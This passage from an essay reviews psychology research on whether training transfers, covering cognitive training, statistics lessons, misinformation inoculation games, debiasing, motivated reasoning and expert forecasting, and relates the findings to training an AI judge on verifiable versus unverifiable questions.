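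Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, combined ten meta-analyses of such programmes. A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies, and pooling meta-analyses in turn shows whether the differences between them are larger than chance would produce. The measure of benefit is

g = (average gain of the trained group − average gain of the control group) / standard deviation of scores before training,

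with a small adjustment for small samples. A g of 0.12 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. In the table, "far tests" means tests of skills unlike the trained one, such as reasoning and language.

| Training and outcome | All control groups | Active control groups only | Active only, corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory, on other memory tasks | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
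| Working memory, on far tests | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Music, on far tests | 0.19 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Chess, on far tests | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| All programmes, including video games, on far tests | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Near transfer remains after every correction, but the measured effect on far transfer disappears, mostly because of the choice of control group. Suppose a school gives one class chess lessons and leaves another class alone. The chess players get extra attention and a break from routine, and they may try harder on the final test because they know they are supposed to have improved. Any gains from these influences would be wrongly attributed to chess. If the other class does a different demanding activity instead, its pupils get most of the same attention and encouragement, so any remaining difference is more likely to come from chess itself. Sala and colleagues counted a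 control group as active only if its activity was engaging and mentally demanding, so watching videos did not qualify.

When training improves reasoning little more than an active control group's activity does, the simplest explanation is that neither has much effect. Both could instead improve reasoning, which would hide a real benefit of training, but many different activities would then have to produce nearly equal improvements. The evidence on chess is thin, since only three studies had active control groups and their combined result is compatible with anything from a slight harm to a benefit of g = 0.25.

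Publication bias explains some of the rest. The typical study had about 20 people per group, which gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the true g is around 0.9. Detecting a g of 0.3 as reliably would take about 175 people per group. Small studies that report a significant benefit have therefore usually overestimated it, and studies that found nothing are less likely to be published. Correcting for this involves judgement. Sala and colleagues generally chose the corrected estimate closest to zero when their main test showed no sign of a benefit, and they assumed that training could not truly make people worse. Their analysis is therefore a poor guide to negative transfer, but their conclusion about benefits depends little on these choices, because the uncorrected average with active control groups is already only 0.04.

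Other meta-analyses have mostly had similar results. *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed* (Aksayli, Sala and Gobet, 2019) found near-zero far transfer across 50 studies of a commercial programme. *Working memory training in typically developing children* (Sala and Gobet) found that children's gains on memory tests were proportional to the tests' similarity to the training, as Thorndike and Woodworth would have expected. These analyses share authors, so they are not independent. But *Reviewing working memory training gains in healthy older adults*, from another group, also reports only a very small and marginally significant effect on reasoning.

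Two meta-analyses, however, reported gains from training. One found a gain of g = 0.24 on tests of solving unfamiliar problems from a form of working-memory training, and the other found a gain of 0.34 on cognitive tests from fast-paced video games. Sala and colleagues argue that the first effect vanishes in studies with active control groups and that the second shows signs of publication bias. A more basic objection is that researchers have looked for transfer in the wrong place. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* describes a literature in which some find transfer very rare and others find it everywhere, provided one knows where to look. One possible place is later learning, since Thorndike and Woodworth had already pointed out that practice might leave people no better at a new task but able to improve at it faster. The 2019 analysis would not detect this, because it covers only tests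 taken immediately after the training.

The results are strong evidence against the idea that demanding mental exercise of any kind improves people's reasoning. They provide much less evidence about whether teaching reasoning directly works, because these programmes didn't teach it. A child who practises chess learns tactics such as forks and pins, but isn't taught how many observations it takes to support a conclusion.

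### Teaching the law of large numbers

In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) taught people the *law of large numbers*, the principle that the larger a random sample is, the more closely it tends to resemble its population. In a session of about 25 minutes, some of the 347 participants read an explanation and watched the experimenter draw samples of gumballs from an urn. Others studied three worked examples from everyday life, and a third group did both. A fourth group read only a one-sentence definition with a brief example, and a fifth received no training.

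Everyone then wrote comments on everyday problems. In one, a man plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes each and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which one pays better. A scorer recorded whether each answer used a statistical idea and, if so, whether it used the idea well. The scorer didn't know what training each person had received.

| Training | Answers that used a statistical idea | Share of these that used it well |
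|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% |
| One-sentence definition | 44% | 58% |
| Explanation and urn | 56% | 67% |
| Worked examples | 54% | 66% |
| Both | 64% | 71% |

Some of the problems involved obvious chance, like the slot machines, some concerned things people can measure, such as sporting results and car repairs, and the rest concerned matters of taste, such as which of two colleges a student would like better. All the worked examples were about measurable things, yet people who studied them improved just as much on the other two kinds of problem. In a second experiment, with 166 university students, Fong and colleagues varied the subject of the examples. Students used statistical ideas in 53% of answers without training, 72% after examples about chance, 81% after examples about measurable things and 79% after examples about taste. Students trained on one kind of problem did no better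 on that kind than students trained on the others.

This looks like far transfer, but the test came straight after the lesson, and the instructions told trained participants that the law of large numbers might help with many of the problems, much like the hint about the fortress. The hint can't have been enough by itself, since reading the definition and being encouraged to use it made almost no difference. But we can't tell from the experiment how many of the trained people would have thought of the law unprompted.

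Trained people might also have learned to object to small samples everywhere. Seven problems tested this by using samples large enough that the objection was not valid. On four of them, training made no noticeable difference to how often people objected anyway. On the other three, about 16% of trained people objected, compared with 10% of untrained people. Multiplying the two percentages in each row of the table gives the share of all answers that used a statistical idea well, which averages about 24% in the untrained groups and 39% in the trained ones. Counting these answers as hits and the mistaken objections on the three problems as false alarms gives a rough d′ of 0.6 without training and 0.7 with it. On those three problems, then, training mostly made people readier to use the law of large numbers, and only slightly better at telling where it applied. They improved more at this on the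 other four, where mistaken objections did not noticeably increase. Greater readiness to use the law also wouldn't explain why the statistical answers were of higher quality.

Another experiment removed the hint. The researchers telephoned 193 men taking an introductory statistics course, half in the first week of term and half in the last, and said they were conducting a survey about sport. One question asked why baseball's Rookie of the Year, the best newcomer of the season, usually does worse in his second year. A statistical answer is that players have good and bad years, and someone who wins the award has probably just had an unusually good one. At the start of term 16% of students gave this kind of answer, and at the end 37% did. On a question about early-season batting averages, the figure rose from 50% to 70%. Answers to two other questions did not improve, and the researchers could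 not explain why. The students may also have learned something from their other courses that term. Even so, many of them applied a classroom rule outside class, to a subject they had no reason to connect with the course.

### Graduate school and mathematics

Longer training has more selective effects. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (1988), Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett tested graduate students of psychology, medicine, law and chemistry on three kinds of everyday reasoning: statistics, the detection of confounding (when something other than the supposed cause explains a result), and the logic of "if". Training in psychology and medicine produced large gains in reasoning about statistics and confounding. Psychology, medical and law students improved on the logic of "if", while chemistry students didn't improve on any of the three.

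Studying chemistry did not help, which suggests that students learn the rules of reasoning their field uses, and that demanding study does not strengthen the mind in general. Psychologists and doctors have to draw conclusions from variable people and imperfect comparisons, while chemists can often control their experiments well enough to avoid these problems. However, the students were not randomly assigned to their fields, so those who chose psychology might have improved in this way anyway.

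Mathematics seems an obvious place to learn the logic of "if". Given the rule "if the letter is A, the number is 4", we can infer from an A that the number is 4. We can also infer from a number other than 4 that the letter isn't A, which is called *modus tollens*. Many people also wrongly infer that a 4 means the letter is A, and that a letter other than A means the number isn't 4.

Attridge and Inglis (2013) followed English sixth-form students for a year and compared those studying mathematics with those studying English literature. The mathematics students became better at rejecting the two invalid inferences, but they also became somewhat more likely to reject modus tollens, which is valid. A test containing only invalid inferences would have missed this second change. The students seem to have come to treat the rule as irrelevant unless the letter is known to be A. This reading works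 in school mathematics, where students usually start from the "if" part and work forwards, and where teachers rarely discuss the logic of "if" explicitly. So a year of work with checkable answers changed how students reasoned outside mathematics, but the change was towards a habit that suits mathematics, not simply towards correct logic.

### Courses in critical thinking

Abrami and colleagues (2015) combined 341 results from experiments on teaching critical thinking, all using standardised tests, and found an average benefit of 0.30 standard deviations. Discussion, realistic problems and individual mentoring seemed to help. The average benefit is well above any found for chess or music with active control groups, but many of the comparison classes in the critical thinking experiments had ordinary lessons, so the figures aren't fully comparable.

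Huber and Kuncel (2016) found a larger gain, about 0.59 standard deviations, during a normal college education. But their figure doesn't separate what students learn at college from what they would have learned by growing older. Weaker students are also more likely to drop out before the final test.

One of the more promising methods is *argument mapping*, in which students draw an argument as a diagram of its conclusion, its reasons and the objections to them. Cullen and colleagues (2018) studied a twelve-week university seminar in which students mapped passages from philosophy papers and received individual feedback every week. On logical-reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, the students improved by 0.71 standard deviations more than a comparison group. On essays that graders marked without knowing who had taken the seminar, they scored 0.87 standard deviations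 higher than students from a parallel lecture course. The researchers didn't assign students to the seminar at random, so those who volunteered for it may have been unusually keen to improve.

Students in the seminar practiced on philosophical arguments whose conclusions nobody could check, and got better at questions with an answer key. Developers hope for transfer in the other direction, from checkable questions to uncheckable ones. The seminar's success makes it more plausible that the two kinds of question share elements, but practice on the checkable kind might not teach those elements. The seminar's students got feedback from teachers who could explain how a philosophical argument worked, and RLVR provides no comparable feedback.

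### Does recognition make the difference?

Rules may transfer only when people recognise that a case calls for them, which would reconcile these results. This explanation fits the fortress experiments well, since most of the students who failed without a hint knew what they needed but didn't think to use it. *Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, describes the same problem in classrooms, where students have often learned a concept but don't realise that it applies to the new material.

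Fong and colleagues' results support this idea. Across all their groups, people used statistical ideas in 75% of answers to problems that obviously involved chance, but in only 33% of answers about matters of taste. Their statistical answers were about equally good in both. Another experiment asked why a traveller who has a superb first meal at a restaurant is usually disappointed when she goes back. Only 5% of students without statistical training suggested that she had been lucky the first time. When the diner chose dishes by dropping a pencil on a menu he couldn't read, 50% suggested luck. The pencil reminded students of chance but didn't improve the quality of their statistical answers. About 10% of untrained students' statistical answers were good, compared with nearly 80% of those from scientists with doctorates.

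In *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983) found that people think statistically more often when it is clear what the sample is and how it arose, when the role of chance is obvious, or when their culture treats the subject as a statistical one. For example, most people would accept that a gambler had a lucky evening, but fewer would attribute a new acquaintance's apparent kindness to having met them on a good day.

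Failure to recognise that a known solution applies doesn't explain every failure to transfer. Even with a hint, about a quarter of the students in one of the fortress experiments never found the solution. When Gick and Holyoak replaced the attack on the fortress with a military parade, which also required troops to converge but for a different reason, success with a hint fell from 76% to 49%. People therefore have to notice that a known case might correspond to the new one and then work out how. The students who proposed spreading radiation over time had seen a resemblance, but it misled them. In the sixth-form study, the rule itself seems to have been at fault. Recognition is hardly relevant to working-memory training and chess, because those programmes offered no rule of reasoning to recognise.

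Part of the recognition problem may be easy to solve for a language model, because a developer can put a reminder in every prompt to check whether the sample is large enough or whether a word has changed its meaning. But the experimenters who told students to use the fortress story already knew that it was relevant. In philosophy, whether a rule is relevant can itself be in dispute. Suppose someone rejects a moral theory because it implies a horrifying verdict in one imaginary case. A student trained to think about sample size might object that one case is a very small sample. That objection is good if our reactions to cases are noisy measurements of the moral truth that we should average, but bad if the theory is meant to hold without exception and the verdict really is wrong, since one counterexample is then enough. A reminder to think about sample size would not help the student decide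 which view of moral intuitions to take.

### Tests with right answers

Nearly all of these experiments measured success on questions with right answers. In the radiation problem, converging rays work and spreading the dose over time doesn't. In the card task, modus tollens is valid whatever letters are on the cards, and the law school test has an answer key. This was sensible, since researchers needed some way to tell whether people had improved, but it means the experiments mostly measure transfer between subject areas rather than from verifiable questions to unverifiable ones.

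Fong and colleagues' problems about taste come closer to being unverifiable. Which of two colleges a student would enjoy more is partly a personal matter, and people reasoned about it more statistically after training. But the scorers graded answers on whether they used the law of large numbers, a proven theorem, and not on whether they reached the right choice. A participant who wrote that the student should trust his own reaction to a visit, because his friends want different things from a college, would have made a reasonable point but been scored as using no statistics. The experiment shows that people can extend an accepted rule to a question of taste, but not that they can weigh considerations without an accepted rule for how much each should count.

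The essays from the argument-mapping seminar are closer still to unverifiable problems, because graders can assess how well a student has understood a philosopher's argument without agreeing on whether its conclusion is true. But those students had practised on philosophy, so their essays don't show what practice on checkable questions would have done. To test that, researchers could teach one group to judge statistical and scientific arguments with an answer key, give a second group an equally demanding course in something else, and then ask both to rate ethical arguments that experts had already graded. If the first group's ratings were closer to the experts', and it had not just become harsher on everything, the skill would have transferred from verifiable problems to unverifiable ones.

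## Experiments on helping people resist misleading arguments

Lessons in statistics and logic teach people to reason well themselves, but a judge of arguments must also cope with people who are trying to mislead it. Psychologists have tried several ways of preparing people for this, training them on material with known faults, such as false news, and sometimes testing them on something different. Of all the experiments on people, these are the closest to the case of the judge that practises on arguments about vaccines and then assesses arguments about population ethics, although the test questions nearly always have an answer key.

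### Inoculation

In the 1960s the psychologist William McGuire suggested that people could build up resistance to persuasion by first meeting weakened arguments, much as exposure to a weakened virus builds resistance to the virus. *Persuading Others to Avoid Persuasion* explains that an *inoculation* first makes people aware that their view is open to attack, often with an explicit warning. They then see a weak version of an argument against the view, with a refutation. When they later meet the argument at full strength, they should have a motive to resist it and a reply to it.

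McGuire began with beliefs that nearly everyone around him held and had never had to defend, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. An inoculation succeeded if a later attack changed these beliefs less than it otherwise would have. By that measure, protecting a false belief against good arguments could also count as success, which makes inoculation a symmetric technique in Davidson's terms.

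Later researchers inoculated people against persuasion techniques, hoping to protect them from arguments that nobody had foreseen. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) studied the use of "fake experts", people who seem to have relevant expertise but don't. The study took its misleading text from a real website, which argues that scientists disagree about global warming because over 31,000 people with science degrees have signed a petition. More than 99% of the signatories have no expertise in climate science. Some of the 392 American participants first read an explanation of the tactic that used an old cigarette advertisement as an example. The advertisement cited the support of 20,679 physicians. The explanation mentioned that similar tactics occur in the climate debate, but it did not mention the petition.

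People who read only the petition text put the share of climate scientists who accept human-caused warming at 44.5% on average. The estimate was 54.5% among people who read neither text, and 51.6% among those who read about the advertisement before the petition. These averages could differ by chance. The result was clearer among strong supporters of free markets, who were the most sceptical about climate change to begin with. The petition made them more sceptical, unless they had read about the advertisement first. They had applied a lesson from tobacco to a subject on which they had firm opinions, though the remark about the climate debate may have served as a hint, like the one in the fortress experiments.

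In another experiment by Cook and colleagues, a relevant fact helped people much more than a lesson about the misleading technique. A news article that gave equal space to mainstream and dissenting scientists lowered people's average estimate of agreement among scientists from 68.9% to 63.5%. The estimate was 70.0% when people first read how the tobacco industry had staged such debates, and 86.1% when they first read about studies that found 97% agreement. A judge of ethical arguments has no figure like the 97%, so it would depend on lessons about technique, which helped less here.

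The best-known inoculation against manipulation techniques is *Bad News*, a free browser game that takes about 15 minutes. Players run a fake-news operation and try to gain followers while staying credible. *Fake news game confers psychological resistance against online misinformation* (Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2019) lists the six techniques players practise: polarising people, playing on emotions, spreading conspiracy theories, trolling, deflecting blame and impersonating others. In the first evaluation, about 14,000 players rated the reliability of the same posts before and after the game, and their ratings of the false posts fell.

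### Protection against what the training left out

Inoculations about one topic can protect attitudes to related topics. In an experiment with 120 young adults, an inoculation against pressure to have unprotected sex also protected their attitudes to binge drinking. In *Examining the “Blanket of Protection” Conferred by Inoculation*, 118 people faced arguments against their attitudes to three topics related to the one the inoculation covered. Inoculated people felt more threatened, argued back more and changed their attitudes less. Arguing back seemed to explain most of the protection.

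Both experiments measured resistance, so someone who argued against everything would score very well. The results suggest that a tendency to resist arguments can spread from one topic to others, but they provide no evidence that people got better at telling which arguments to resist.

*Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, 2022) used real examples to test whether the games also help players resist misinformation that uses none of the six techniques. Among 1,216 players, ratings of misinformation fell by 0.37 standard deviations when nearly all of it used a technique from the game. Among 968 players who rated false headlines without those techniques, ratings fell by only 0.10. The 968 players saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it, with the order varied between players. Ratings of one set were lower after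 the game than before it, but ratings of the other set were not. Neither experiment had a comparison group, so some of the change may have come from taking the survey twice.

### Better judgement or more suspicion?

Players who rate false posts lower after a game may have become more suspicious of all posts. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game about Covid, *Go Viral!*, to separate discrimination from response bias. It measured discrimination as, in essence, the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true post above a randomly chosen false one.

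Suspicion alone can make players' ratings fall more for false posts than for true ones, although researchers had often taken this pattern to mean that players' judgement had improved. Suppose someone with a d′ of 1.5 believes 93% of true posts and 50% of false ones. If they start to demand stronger evidence, they might believe 84% of true posts and 31% of false ones. Their belief in false posts has fallen about twice as much as their belief in true ones, but their d′ is still 1.5.

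The table gives Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's pooled results, in standard deviations. People in the comparison groups played Tetris or did nothing.

| | Gain in discrimination | Increase in suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Players of the two games | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Comparison groups | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Difference | 0.08 | 0.41 |

The difference in suspicion probably isn't due to chance, but the difference in discrimination easily could be. The published figures imply a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to 0.4 for the difference in discrimination, so the data were too limited to rule out a useful gain.

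In the first large study of Bad News, players got somewhat better at telling true posts from false ones. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute this to the choice of posts. They argue that the true posts were so obviously reliable that even a suspicious player would have trusted them, while the false posts were ambiguous enough that their reliability ratings had plenty of room to fall.

Four teams of Canadian undergraduates then repeated one of the original experiments with more true posts. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports that among student participants who played Bad News, belief fell by 0.58 standard deviations for false posts and 0.51 for true ones. Across all 353 participants, the game had no detectable effect on the ability to tell true posts from false ones.

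A study of 1,002 people in India had looked like an exception, with a gain in discrimination of 0.45. However, everyone in it saw one set of headlines before the game and a different set afterwards, and the second set may have been easier to judge. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham varied the order of the sets for 150 Indian participants and found no gain in discrimination and no overall increase in suspicion. Even the participants who saw the headlines in the original order didn't improve, so the order may not fully explain the earlier gain.

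Proponents of inoculation have replied with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. In it, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) combined 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that games and videos both consistently improved discrimination without making people more suspicious. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a review of 42 studies, also reports that inoculation lowered belief in misinformation and raised belief in accurate information. But Seabrooke and colleagues note that belief in real news mostly fell in the studies included in both this review and the critical reanalysis.

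In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford points out that all 33 experiments in the larger analysis came from the proponents' own research group. If the false posts in these experiments share unrealistic giveaways, people could learn to spot the giveaways without becoming much better at judging real news, and more experiments of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem. Stafford still considers the analysis a good reason to think somewhat better of inoculation.

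The two sides may be closer on discrimination than they appear, since a small improvement would fit both the large analysis and the range of −0.2 to 0.4. They clearly disagree about suspicion. For Bad News, the Canadian results favour the critics because they came from an independent group that set out to include enough true posts.

Some researchers also disagree about what inoculation should achieve. Roozenbeek and colleagues say that Bad News is meant to help people recognise manipulative techniques, not tell true claims from false ones. In five experiments described by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, researchers from Cornell and MIT found that an inoculation against emotional language helped people recognise emotional manipulation, but not distinguish true content from false. One reason, Seabrooke and colleagues suggest, is that reputable newspapers use some of the same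 techniques. For instance, their coverage can be highly polarised.

A judge can recognise a technique without knowing the correct answer, so this capability could carry over to ethics. But the judge wouldn't know how much the technique should count against an ethical argument, which is the same problem Davidson's detectors have.

Feedback may help when the correct answers are known. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues had people practise judging posts after an inoculation game and told them how they had done. In the experiment with the largest gain, discrimination improved by 0.19 standard deviations and people became slightly less suspicious. In another experiment, which compared the game Bad News with and without the exercises, the gain with them was only 0.06. Practice with feedback resembles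 training a model judge on checked verdicts more closely than the games alone do, and it needs known answers for the same reason.

### Training people against their own biases

People can also mislead themselves by looking only for evidence that supports what they already think, which is one form of *confirmation bias*. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested whether a single training session could reduce this and five other biases. Some participants watched a video that explained the biases. Others played a detective game that gave them chances to make biased judgements, then showed them where they had gone wrong and let them practise. Playing a game reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months later. Watching a video reduced it by about 19% or more at both times.

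People could produce such results by recognising the type of question and recalling what the trainers wanted. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) removed this cue. In the study, 290 graduate students received the training and also had to solve a business case for their course. Because of scheduling, some had the training before the case, sometimes weeks before, and others had it afterwards. Nobody told them that the two were connected.

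The case, modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, was about a racing team deciding whether to race after a series of engine failures. Cold weather doesn't seem to matter if we look only at the races in which the engine failed, but we can see that it is dangerous once we include the races in which the engine held up. Students who had already had the training were 29% less likely to choose to race, the worse option. Their written answers suggested that this was because they had been less selective in looking for support for their first idea.

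This is some of the best evidence that training can work in a new setting without a reminder. The timetable was not truly randomized, but students had no obvious way to choose their slots based on how biased they were. The training probably affected disposition more than capability, since graduate students already know how to compare races with and without failures, and most of them needed the inclination to do so. The evidence is limited, though, because the case had a better answer that the data supported, and students had no political or moral reason to want the team to race.

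### Neutral and contested questions

People may fail to use a skill when they don't like where it leads. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, tested this by giving 1,111 American adults a table of invented results. One version was about a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

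Only 75% of the patients who used the cream got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't, but at a glance the cream seems to work because 223 is by far the largest number. Other participants saw the same four numbers presented as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns in public, with cities in place of patients and crime in place of the rash. The researchers also swapped the column headings for half of the participants, so that the numbers supported the opposite conclusion.

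People who were better with numbers were more likely to get the skin cream problem right. On the handgun problem, being good with numbers helped mainly when the right answer fit a person's politics. Highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when its conclusion fit their politics than when it didn't, compared with a gap of 25 points among less numerate people. Kahan and colleagues called this *motivated numeracy*. Their explanation is that people who like the answer they get at a glance stop there, while people who dislike it look harder, and only the more numerate of them find the right comparison.

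Participants were randomly assigned to a version of the table, so those who saw the handgun data were on average as able to read it as those who saw the skin-cream data. The difference in the two groups' performance is therefore evidence about their disposition to use that skill. It would count against transfer if the most skilled reasoners were the most selective in using their skill.

That last part of the finding has held up poorly. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A Preregistered Replication of Motivated Numeracy*, did not confirm that political bias grows with numeracy. Lind, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022), in *Motivated Reasoning When Assessing the Effects of Refugee Intake*, gave Swedes a similar table and found that their attitudes to refugees affected how they read it, but the more numerate were less prone to this. People therefore seem to read contested data less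 fairly than neutral data, but the evidence that numeracy makes this worse is weak.

*Susceptibility to Misinformation about COVID-19 Vaccines* (2024) reports a similar bias in three experiments with 961 British and American participants, who strongly tended to accept claims that fitted their attitude to the vaccines, whether or not the claims were true. Because this response bias depends on the conclusion, someone could have it without leaning towards acceptance or rejection overall. An experimenter who averaged over both sides of the debate might therefore miss it.

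Training can help people judge contested material, but perhaps unevenly. *Gamified inoculation reduces susceptibility to misinformation from political ingroups* (Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2024) found that an inoculation game made people less susceptible even to misinformation from publishers on their own political side. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, an inoculation focused on accuracy made people slightly better at spotting false claims that favoured delaying action on climate change, but no better at spotting false claims that favoured action.

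Greater intelligence is apparently not much protection either. Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013), in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, reviewed research on *myside bias*, the tendency to produce and evaluate evidence in a way that favours one's existing opinions, and concluded that it is nearly unrelated to intelligence. In one experiment, American students read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and 78% of them thought the United States should ban it. Other students read the same about an American car, and only 51% thought Germany should ban it. Students with high scores on the university entrance test were no less biased than the rest.

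Whether to ban a dangerous car is partly a question of values, so there is no answer key for scoring either group. We can still see the bias, because the two groups judged the same facts differently depending on whose car it was. Experimenters could test a judge of ethical arguments in the same way, by reversing which side an argument favours while keeping its quality the same. A difference in the judge's response would not always be a fault, since a person with good reasons for a belief should be harder to convince that it is wrong. But it is difficult to see what good reason the students could have had for judging the same facts differently.

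Because myside bias is only weakly linked to intelligence, better general reasoning is less likely to reduce it as a side effect. Practice aimed at the bias might still reduce it, since a trait can respond to practice even if it is unrelated to intelligence. The debiasing experiments are somewhat encouraging, but a lesson that worked on a problem about racing engines might not work on questions about gun control.

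## Studies of forecasters, strategists and philosophers

Professionals may practise one kind of judgement for thirty years, whereas a lesson or a game lasts minutes. If practice ever makes people good at questions whose answers can't be checked, people who work on such questions for a living should be good at them. Professionals also differ in how much feedback they get. A nurse learns within days whether a patient was ill, a political forecaster may wait a decade for an answer, and a moral philosopher may never get one.

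### When experience produces skill

For decades, two groups of psychologists gave nearly opposite advice about experts. Gary Klein studied fire commanders and nurses and came to admire their intuition. Daniel Kahneman ran experiments in which people's intuitions, including professionals', were wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two report that after comparing their views for several years, they agreed on most questions of fact and differed mainly in how much they enjoyed seeing experts fail.

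Kahneman and Klein treat skilled intuition as recognition. A chess master knows perhaps 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces, and a good move comes to mind because the position resembles some of them. Nurses caring for newborns could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Kahneman and Klein conclude that such skill requires cues that reliably predict what happens next, and enough practice with quick, clear feedback to learn those cues.

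When these conditions aren't met, people still have intuitions and feel sure of them. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt strongly that he knew what each candidate was like, and this feeling did not weaken when statistics from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he infected them and made his predictions come true. Philosophers who rely on the agreement of former students risk a milder version of this error, because they taught those students the intuitions in question.

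Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers disagreed about experts because they had studied different kinds of work. Shanteau found skill in livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and mathematicians, and poor performance in stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts. A livestock judge repeatedly sees similar animals and can learn from mistakes, while an intelligence analyst has to predict what people will do in situations that rarely repeat. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that decision-making expertise exists but emerges only under particular conditions.

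Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared among both the skilled and the unskilled, because they are good at some of their tasks and not others. An auditor may be reliable on unpaid invoices but much less so on signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise* and believe it is the rule. Kahneman worries most about professionals who get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements and then bring the resulting confidence, perhaps with less of the skill, to long-term ones, where feedback is late, sparse and ambiguous.

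Strategists seem to have expertise in some of their tasks but not in others. Kahneman and Klein say that in warfare, as in poker, the best moves reliably improve the odds, even though any one of them may fail. By contrast, they say long-range political forecasting offers hardly any cues worth learning. An officer could therefore have excellent judgement about an attack but no special insight into whether the war will make the region more stable in thirty years.

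The two conditions concern judgements that come to mind without deliberate reasoning. A philosopher can also write an argument down and check each step, but people have to remember to check. In 1969 Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked experts in statistics, two of whom had written textbooks on the subject, how large a sample they would want in various studies. The experts relied on intuition and chose badly. They failed to apply rules they certainly knew, just as the students who had read about the fortress failed to use what they had read.

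It is also unclear what the conditions would mean in ethics. A nurse's cue is valid if babies who show it tend to fall ill, but no later event would show that an intuition about the IVF case was right. Andow (2015), in *Expecting moral philosophers to be reliable*, nevertheless argues that philosophers get enough feedback on the quality of their intuitions. Without outcomes, this feedback would have to come from sources such as colleagues' objections or conflicts with the philosopher's other beliefs. Both can expose a bad intuition, though probably not one that the whole profession shares.

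### Political experts and forecasting tournaments

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living to estimate the probabilities of future events. His 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, covers 284 experts and tens of thousands of forecasts. A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as an increase, a decrease or little change.

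Researchers often score such forecasts with the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared errors:

B = Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)².

Here pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to outcome i, and oᵢ is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and complete confidence in a wrong outcome scores 2. Someone who gives each of three outcomes a probability of one third scores 0.67 whatever happens, so an expert who does no better has told us nothing. Forecasters get the best score on average by stating the probabilities they believe, which discourages both overconfidence and excessive caution.

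According to Kahneman and Klein's summary, the experts' long-term political forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. They blame the task rather than the experts. They argue that the twentieth century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but they doubt that anyone could know how.

Tetlock found that experts who drew on many ideas and doubted their own theories made better forecasts than those who explained everything with one big idea. This is a difference in how people reason, so it could plausibly matter in ethics too. But Tetlock did not assign these styles at random, and people with good judgement may just be more willing to doubt themselves.

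Later experiments tested whether training could improve forecasts. From 2011 the American intelligence community sponsored a four-year series of forecasting tournaments on world events, mostly with questions that would be resolved within about a year. Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues randomly assigned some volunteers to a short course and others to no training. The course taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for common biases. Mellers and colleagues reported in 2014 that both training and working in teams made forecasts more accurate. Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that the training, which took less than an hour, consistently improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% over the four years.

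The gain is small in absolute terms. Someone who gives 70% to an event that then happens, and 30% to its not happening, scores 0.18. Improving that score by 6% to 11% is equivalent to saying 71% or 72% instead. That is still a good result for less than an hour of training, and it came from applying general advice to a wide range of political subjects. But every question had an answer that could be checked, so the gain is evidence of transfer between subjects, not of transfer to unverifiable questions.

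The organisers also picked the most accurate forecasters each year, about the top 2%, and put them in teams together. These *superforecasters* owe their reputation largely to selection, so their record is weak evidence of what training can do for an ordinary person. Selection corresponds to Shulman's plan of choosing the AI system with the best record, and the short course is closer to RLVR.

### Accuracy now and beliefs about 2100

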